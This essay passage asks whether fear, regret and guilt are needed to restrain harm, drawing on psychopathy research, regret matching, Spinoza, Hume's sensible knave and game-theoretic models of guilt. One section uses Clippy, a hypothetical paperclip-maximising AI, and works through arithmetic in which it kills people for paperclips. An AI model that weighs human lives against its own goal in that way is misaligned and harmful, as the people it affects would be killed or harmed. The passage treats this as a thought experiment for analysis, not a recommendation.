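Feeling regret is evidently not enough to make people choose in ways that avoid it. Failing to use expected regret isn't enough to make people dangerous either, since people with obsessive-compulsive disorder also fail to use it and aren't dangerous. *Counterfactual Processing of Economic Action-Outcome Alternatives in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* notes that many of them have an inflated sense of responsibility, which may protect others regardless of how they play a game for points. A group that used expected regret without ever feeling regret would show that the feeling is unnecessary, but none of these studies found one.

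### A woman who feels almost no fear

A rare genetic illness destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in an American woman whom researchers call S.M. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2011) took her to a pet shop that sold snakes and spiders, walked her through a haunted house and showed her horror films. None of it frightened her. She said she hated snakes, but she held one for several minutes and kept asking to touch the more dangerous ones. In the haunted house, she poked one of the actors in the head, which startled him.

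She has been the victim of several crimes and threats. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park, and she walked through the same park the next day. Yet she is not known for harming others, and she reports feeling the basic emotions other than fear, including sadness and anger. If fear were the main thing that kept people from attacking each other, we would expect her to have been violent.

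S.M. is also hard to explain with simple theories of psychopathy. Many researchers attribute psychopathy to a weak amygdala, but she has almost no amygdala and is not callous. She also has trouble recognising fear in other people's faces, which should weaken Blair's mechanism in her. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (2005) found that she recognised it normally when they told her to look at the eyes. Newman's prisoners also did much better when somebody directed their attention to what mattered. Perhaps she gets enough information about people's distress from their voices and words.

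Her case refutes the claim that anyone without fear would do harm, but it leaves open whether fear restrains people who are tempted. S.M. may seldom have wanted to hurt anyone, so fear may have had little to prevent. Her illness probably destroyed the amygdala gradually during childhood, so she may have learned not to hit other children while she could still feel fear. And since fear sometimes drives people to attack, its absence could have prevented some harm as well as allowed some. She also isn't completely fearless. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues reported that breathing air high in carbon dioxide made her panic.

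### Concern and remorse disappear together

Lacking distress at other people's suffering, and the remorse that grows out of it, probably matters more than lacking fear. S.M. lacks fear but seems harmless, while the two adults injured in infancy lacked remorse and hurt many of the people around them. Psychopathic people differ less clearly in fear than Lykken thought, but a lack of remorse is one of the signs clinicians use to recognise them. The evidence for this ranking is modest because it comes from a handful of patients and from traits that predict violence weakly.

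It is also uncertain whether remorse helps restrain harmful action. In the guilt pill example, one man passed up a gain of 5 because his concern for his rival (3) and the guilt he expected (4) together outweighed it. A psychopathic man with 0.5 of each would take the gain. Normal remorse would raise his total to 4.5 and normal concern would raise it to 3.5, so neither alone would stop him. We can conclude from comparing the two men that something the psychopathic man lacks is important, but not how much of the difference comes from remorse.

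To separate remorse from concern for others, we would need people who care about others but feel no remorse. The closest example may be someone like Keiran Harris, a podcast producer who describes his own case in *Luisa and Keiran on free will* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2023). Harris says that he never feels enduring guilt or shame. About once a week he has a pang that lasts about ten minutes, though the worst, such as after making his wife sad, last until he goes to sleep. He experiences these pangs as anxiety, does not endorse them, and talks himself out of them by reflecting that nobody could have acted differently.

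Harris recommends replacing blame with compassion and attention to what will happen next. He would still lock up violent people, but only to protect others, and he would feel sorry for them. He doubts that the thought of an unpleasant prison would deter a man about to murder a family. He calls his own freedom from guilt a kind of superpower and claims it has no real downsides.

This is one man's account of himself, and his wife and colleagues might describe the downsides differently. He also had what he calls a pretty normal relationship to guilt when he was young, so he may still be following habits that guilt helped form. He still feels some guilt, most strongly when he has hurt someone he loves, and a few hours of remorse may be all that a considerate person needs.

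## What a rational agent without these feelings would do

Keiran Harris still feels guilty for a few hours after making his wife sad. We have to turn to imaginary cases for an agent that feels nothing at all. In an online argument about whether bad feelings are ever useful, one participant wrote as Clippy, an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to create as many paperclips as possible. When someone asked what stopped Clippy from murdering people it disliked, it replied that they might still help to make paperclips.

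The questioner then asked how Clippy would feel if it killed someone and later learned that the victim had been planning to make paperclips. Clippy said it would review the reasoning that led to the killing, but didn't say that it would feel bad. If it could find better rules that would avoid such killings without preventing too much paperclip production, it would adopt them.

### Choosing and learning without feeling

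A rational agent without fear or remorse chooses the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, it multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds these up for each option. Suppose a machine that values only paperclips could kill a man and melt down his car to make 1,000 of them. If it spares him, there is a 10% chance that he will make 20,000. Sparing him is worth an expected 2,000 paperclips, so the machine spares him. If the chance were 4%, sparing him would be worth only 800, and the machine would kill him.

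Faced with the same decision, an agent that values a human life as much as a million paperclips would spare the man even if he will never make a paperclip. Neither agent feels anything, and they differ only in what they value. Whether an agent without fear or remorse would do harm therefore depends on its values.

Suppose Clippy reviews its decision to kill 100 people for 1,000 paperclips each, when three of them would have made 20,000 each if spared. Compared with sparing everyone, it gained 100,000 − 60,000 = 40,000 paperclips. A background check would have identified two of the three. If the check uses 100 paperclips per person, the gain rises to 98,000 − 20,000 − 10,000 = 68,000, so Clippy adopts it. If the check uses 500 per person, the gain is only 28,000, and Clippy continues without it. With the 100-paperclip check, Clippy has learned from its mistake but still kills 98 people. Its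 review differs from remorse because it includes no concern for the people harmed.

A bad result alone would not make a rational agent without fear or remorse change its rules, because a good decision can still turn out badly. McQueen (2017) similarly argues in *When Should we Regret?* that people should never regret a decision that was justified at the time.

Regret itself can be a number. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a way of playing a repeated game that they call regret matching. In its simplest version, a player calculates after each round

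regret for an option = average payoff from always choosing it − actual average payoff,

assuming that everyone else would have acted as they did. He counts negative regrets as zero. In the next round, he chooses each option with a probability proportional to his regret for it.

Suppose a street trader can sell umbrellas, ice cream or newspapers, with the weather as the other player. In ten days he has earned £400. He would have earned £600 by always selling umbrellas, £500 with ice cream and £300 with newspapers, so his average daily regrets are £20, £10 and zero. On the eleventh day he happens to choose umbrellas. The sun shines and he earns £20, but he would have earned £140 with ice cream and £50 with newspapers.

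| | Regret after 10 days | Chance of choosing it on day 11 | Regret after 11 days | Chance of choosing it on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | £20 | 67% | £18.18 | 48% |
| Ice cream | £10 | 33% | £20 | 52% |
| Newspapers | £0 | 0% | £0 | 0% |

The rule works just as well if the trader doesn't mind the lost sales, or if he is a computer program. Whatever the weather, his average earnings in the long run will be no worse than if he had always sold the single best product.

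In Hart and Mas-Colell's main version, the player compares his last choice with the alternatives and sometimes repeats it despite his regret. If everyone plays this way, the pattern of play approaches correlated equilibria, in which each player follows a private signal and none could gain by ignoring it, much as drivers obey traffic lights. The occasional repetition prevents endless switching. Suppose two friends want to meet, but one goes to the café and the other to the library. Both regret their choice, and if they always switched after a regret, they would swap places forever.

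Regret matching also avoids the mistake of the learner who gave up an act after three punishments and never found out that the punisher had left town. It takes account of how the untried option would have turned out, as long as the player can find that out.

The psychopathic men in the experiment with the wheels felt regret but did not use it when making choices. Regret matching uses a calculated regret that involves no feeling, so an agent can learn from regret without suffering, though people may not be able to. But the rule considers only the player's own earnings. A pickpocket who followed it would treat every full wallet he had left alone as a missed gain, and would steal more.

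### Spinoza and Bittner against repentance

Some philosophers would deny that the trader regrets anything. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* argues that the thought "how much better if it had been otherwise" becomes regret only if it hurts. Other philosophers have believed that people would be better off having the thought without the pain.

Baruch Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that reason can lead us to do anything a passive emotion leads us to do, without that emotion (Part IV, proposition 59). A judge, for example, can condemn a guilty man out of concern for the public, without hatred or anger. Spinoza also argued that repentance is not a virtue and does not arise from reason (proposition 54). He thought that someone who repents is wretched twice over, because a bad desire overcame him before he acted and sadness overcomes him afterward. In *Spinoza in retrospect*, Harris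 connects this view with Spinoza's belief that eternal laws determine everything that happens, which makes remorse over past folly futile.

Spinoza still thought repentance was useful for most people. In a note to proposition 54, he says that people seldom live by reason, so repentance, humility, hope and fear do more good than harm, and that the crowd is terrifying when it is not afraid. He thought that bad feelings restrain most people, though a wise person does not need them. Proposition 59 is only about what reason can do, and someone who does not yet live by reason may have nothing to replace repentance if it is taken away. Similarly, Spinoza thought pity was useless to the wise, but he calls a person inhuman if neither reason nor pity moves him to help others.

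*Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?* (Bittner, 1992) makes no such exception for the unwise. According to Briley's summary in *The Normative Justifications of Regret* (2019), the objection is that regret is unreasonable because it adds a second pain to that of the original act. One reply is that someone who regrets nothing cuts his own acts out of his life. Bittner answers that a person can admit what he did and add that it is history, and that he is no longer to be found in it.

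*The 'constitutive thought' of regret* asks us to imagine hearing this from someone who had done us great harm. It also argues that a person who has truly reformed should regret his old acts more, since he now rejects them. If he cannot recognize himself in the man who did them, it is unclear what he means by "I did that".

These replies are good, but they mainly defend owning up to the act, and a person could do that, and make the amends Véliz recommends, without feeling any pain. *On Regretting Things I Didn't Do and Couldn't Have Done* (Holroyd, 2017) discusses the philosopher Jay Wallace's view that regret resembles an intention because, although it looks back, it is connected to what a person will value in future. If Wallace is right, an agent without feelings could have much of what makes regret worthwhile.

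### Hume's sensible knave

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, follows it as a general rule, and cheats whenever he can do so safely. Hume admitted that he would have trouble finding an answer to satisfy such a man. A man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy, Hume wrote, has lost a considerable motive to virtue.

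Hume still thought that the knave chooses badly, because he gives up peace of mind and a sense of his own integrity for "worthless toys". This will not persuade a knave who gets no pleasure from integrity. Hume also replied, more practically, that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation and in secret tend to give in to some larger temptation and get caught.

Suppose the knave gains 4 from each swindle and would lose 100 in trust if exposed. Cheating is worth it if the chance of exposure is below 4%. If he judges ten occasions to be safe and is right about nine of them, he gains 40, loses 100, and ends up 60 worse off than an honest man. If he had recognised that the tenth was unsafe and not cheated, he would have ended up 36 better off than the honest man. Hume's practical reply therefore applies to knaves with poor judgement, but not to a sufficiently good calculator.

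The knave, like a psychopathic person, lacks both guilt and concern for others. An agent that lacked only guilt would still take other people's losses into account, even when it was sure to get away with cheating them.

### Whether an agent would delete its guilt

An agent that cares about people has a reason not to become a knave, even if it feels no horror at the prospect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, has used a thought experiment in which somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill if he took it. He would be content with killing afterwards, but that doesn't count in the pill's favour, because he judges the future by the values he has now. A machine without feelings could reason the same way. If it counted each death as a loss of 1,000 and expected the pill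 to lead to three deaths, it would refuse the pill for any reward below 3,000 on the same scale.

Yvain describes a gradual version in his essay *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes*. Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He might reasonably accept, since he would still be very unlikely to murder anyone and could do a lot of good with the money. But each pill makes the next slightly easier to accept. If he wants the money, he should first bind himself to stop at, say, 95% of his original reluctance.

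Deleting guilt need not change what an agent values, so Gandhi's reason for refusing the murder pill does not automatically apply. Suppose the clerk could delete her guilt. When she is calm, she gives the harm to her colleague its full weight. She would gain 4 from a theft and her colleague would lose 10, so she values the theft at −6. If she would weigh it the same way as she reaches for the bag, her guilt prevents nothing and she can safely delete it.

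But temptation may distort her judgement. If she gives her colleague's loss only 0.3 of its proper weight when she sees the money, that loss counts as 3 instead of 10. With 2 units of expected guilt, she leaves the money alone, because her gain of 4 is less than 3 + 2. Without the guilt, she takes it. If this happens five times a year, deleting her guilt would make the results 5 × 6 = 30 units worse by her own calm judgement.

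She can weigh this against the guilt she feels about things that harm nobody. If that guilt comes to 12 units a year, she should keep her guilt. If it comes to 40, she should delete all of it, unless she can remove only the useless part.

An agent therefore has a reason to keep its guilt if it expects to act against its present values later, or if guilt helps it notice harm it would otherwise overlook. An agent that always noticed the harm and never wavered would have neither reason. A man who calmly judges that his rival's life matters less than what he would gain by killing him would also have neither reason, and would gladly take the guilt-removing pill.

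### Guilt that other people can see

Even an agent that never wavers might keep its guilt because guilt reassures other people, like the angel on the lawyer's shoulder in *Guilt*. The economist Robert Frank made the best-known argument of this kind in *Passions within Reason* (1988). If guilt keeps people honest when nobody is watching, and others can recognise guilt-prone people because moral emotions are hard to fake, then guilt-prone people can find each other and make deals that nobody would offer the knave.

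The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3 | You get 0 |
| You defect | You get 5 | You get 1 |

A player who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other does, because defecting gets the player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two such players get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

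Now suppose that a player feels guilt G if she defects against someone who cooperated. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − G to her. If G is above 2, this is less than the 3 she would get by cooperating, so she will return cooperation. Guilt doesn't protect her from a defector, who leaves her with 0 if she cooperates. If she can tell that he will defect, her best response is still to defect.

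If she can't tell, she has to guess. Let q be the probability that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3q to her, and defecting is worth

q(5 − G) + (1 − q),

so she cooperates if q is more than 1/(G − 1). With 3 units of guilt, she needs to think that the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. With 6 units, 20% is enough. Stronger guilt thus makes her easier to exploit. If she cooperates with a stranger who has a 25% chance of cooperating, she earns 0.75 on average, when defecting would have earned her 2.

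Guilt benefits people who can be selective about whom they cooperate with. Two guilt-prone players who recognise each other get 3 each, and neither feels any guilt, because neither defects. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise a cooperator. Strangers talked for half an hour, then privately made their choices in a similar game and predicted what the others had done. About a quarter of all players defected, compared with more than half of those who were expected to defect. The predictions were much better than chance, but many were wrong. Players could make promises while they talked, so their predictions may have depended more on what others said than on what others felt.

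Frank's argument applies to vengeful anger as well as guilt. In one of his examples, a thief covets a man's $200 briefcase, and taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. An owner who acts only on this calculation will let the matter drop, and a thief who knows this can rob him safely. The thief would do better to avoid an owner known for losing his temper. So the need to be believed could lead an agent to keep a feeling that stops it from doing harm, or one that occasionally drives it to do harm even when it loses by doing so.

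### When guilt evolves

If guilt brings people good partners, natural selection might favour it. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) says guilt needs such an explanation because much of what guilty people do puts them at an immediate disadvantage. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (2016) asks whether guilt might therefore benefit the group while harming the individual.

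In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, O'Connor (2016) looks for ways that guilt benefits the individual. Her models contain no emotions, but show which behaviours spread when successful strategies become more common. If guilt causes one of those behaviours in people, she concludes that selection favours guilt to some degree. For example, a hunter whose guilt makes him share his meat does well in a group that returns favours and punishes stinginess.

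Guilt can also keep people committed to joint work. In a game called the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 3 each, anyone who goes after a hare gets 2, and someone who hunts a stag alone gets 0. Guilt about deserting a partner is useful to a hunter if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to hunt the stag, because the average return from hunting it is then more than 3 × 2/3 = 2. This suggests that guilt can strengthen cooperation in a group where most people already cooperate but would be a disadvantage where few do.

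*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models what guilt does after a mistake. Pairs of players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for about 20 rounds on average, and players occasionally defect by accident. A "grim" player never forgives a defection, so one accident ruins a good partnership. Guilt-prone players apologise after defecting by accident and forgive others who apologise. This makes them vulnerable to fakers, who defect and apologise every time.

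A simplified calculation shows how much a faker's earnings depend on whether people can spot him. It leaves out accidents and assumes that apologies don't reduce earnings and that a victim never trusts a player again after one of his apologies fails. Two guilt-prone players then earn 2 each per round, or 40 each over 20 rounds. A faker earns 3 per round from a guilt-prone partner while she believes him, and 1 per round afterwards.

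| Chance that each fake apology works | Faker's average total |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60 |
| 95% | 40.5 |
| 90% | 33.8 |
| 50% | 23.8 |

A faker whom everyone believes does much better than an honest player. If people see through just one fake apology in 20, he loses nearly all of that advantage, because he has to apologise after every round and being caught once is enough to end it.

Making players give up some of their payoff to apologize works for the same reason. If each apology takes away 1, a faker whom everyone believes apologizes about 20 times and ends up with 40, no better than an honest player. A guilt-prone player who slips in 1% of rounds apologizes once in every five partnerships. O'Connor gives the example of a worker who steals a cupcake and offers to clean the whole cupcake factory. Like the lawyer's public whipping, this would not be worth it for someone who meant to cheat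 again.

But the cost also hurts honest people. When Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated populations with different starting mixtures, guilt-prone players took over most often at an apology cost of 0.4 if fake apologies worked 95% of the time, and at 0.2 if they worked 90% of the time. When fake apologies worked less often than that, any cost made guilt less likely to spread. Guilt also did better when partnerships lasted longer. But a population of defectors was stable under all these conditions, so the model shows that guilt can survive once it is common enough, not that it had to evolve.

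*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) examines whether guilt should depend on the other person's guilt. Some players defect at first, feel guilty and reform, whatever their partner feels. Others feel guilty only if their partner does too, so they have to put some effort into watching their partner.

This example uses the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 over ten rounds and leaves out the points deducted for guilt and for watching. A player who reforms regardless gets 1 in the first round against a committed defector and nothing after that, while he gets 46. A player who waits for her partner to feel guilty keeps defecting against him, and they get 10 each. Two players who reform get 28 each. Unconditional guilt therefore does badly in a population where anyone may meet anyone. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that it can survive on networks where players meet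 only their neighbours, because guilt-prone players form clusters that shelter them from defectors. Together, the two kinds of guilt dominated over a wider range of deductions on networks than in a fully mixed population, which made cooperation more common.

In all these models, guilt comes with better behaviour, but people can feel guilty without behaving better. *Theories of Regret*, a blog post that describes itself as armchair speculation, suggests that some brains produce sincere, tearful regret while somehow blocking the change in behaviour. This would benefit a person if his act harmed him only through other people's disapproval and his misery made them forgive him. Because he would not be lying, even a partner who was good at detecting lies would still trust him.

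The post predicts that for such people, outside punishment would work better than regret, even if the regret hurt more. A strong habit would be enough to explain a man who weeps and reoffends, without an evolutionary story. But the possibility that real guilt doesn't change behavior is a problem for Frank's argument, because a partner needs evidence that the guilt will change what the person does, not just that it is real. O'Connor adds that people can fake guilt fairly well because, unlike fear or anger, it has no distinctive facial expression.

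### A binding policy in place of the feeling

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town if she believes his promise to pay her £100 when they arrive. Once he is in town, he will gain nothing by paying. A man who picks the best option at each moment would not pay, and the driver can see this, so she leaves him there. She would give a lift to a man who would feel £150 worth of guilt if he didn't pay, and also to a man who feels no guilt but has a firm policy of keeping such promises.

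In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a "constrained maximiser", someone who cooperates with people disposed to do the same and does not cheat them when the chance arises. This disposition benefits those who have it as long as people can judge each other's dispositions well enough. The argument does not depend on constrained maximisers feeling bad about cheating.

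Rosenstock and O'Connor are trying to explain why people have guilt, and do not claim that cooperation requires it. They accept that an organism can behave altruistically without guilt, just as other animals can eat without the long necks that giraffes evolved to reach leaves. Even the guilt-prone players in their simulations follow a policy without feeling anything.

People can abandon a policy after adopting it. The man in the desert may sincerely resolve to pay and then, in town, find a persuasive reason to make an exception. Guilt discourages this by making the exception unpleasant. A deposit could also discourage it. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma gives a referee 3 units, which the referee will keep if the player exploits a cooperator. The player's choices will be the same as if she felt 3 units of guilt for doing so. But the referee has to find out what she did, whereas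 people can feel guilty about a theft that nobody else ever discovers.

An agent committed to a policy follows it even when no one is watching. Convincing others of that commitment is harder, because the sensible knave, who cheats when he expects to get away with it, will claim to have the same policy. Computer programs have an advantage because they can let others inspect their code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. People have to rely on reputation, gestures that require sacrifice, and imperfect signs of what the other person feels.

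A policy of returning cooperation, even one the agent could never break, protects only those who have something to offer. Clippy could keep every promise it made to steelworkers and still kill a retired poet for the metal in his car. People often feel guilty about harming strangers or animals that could never repay them, usually because they already care what happens to those strangers or animals. An agent that cared as much about the poet could spare him without feeling anything.
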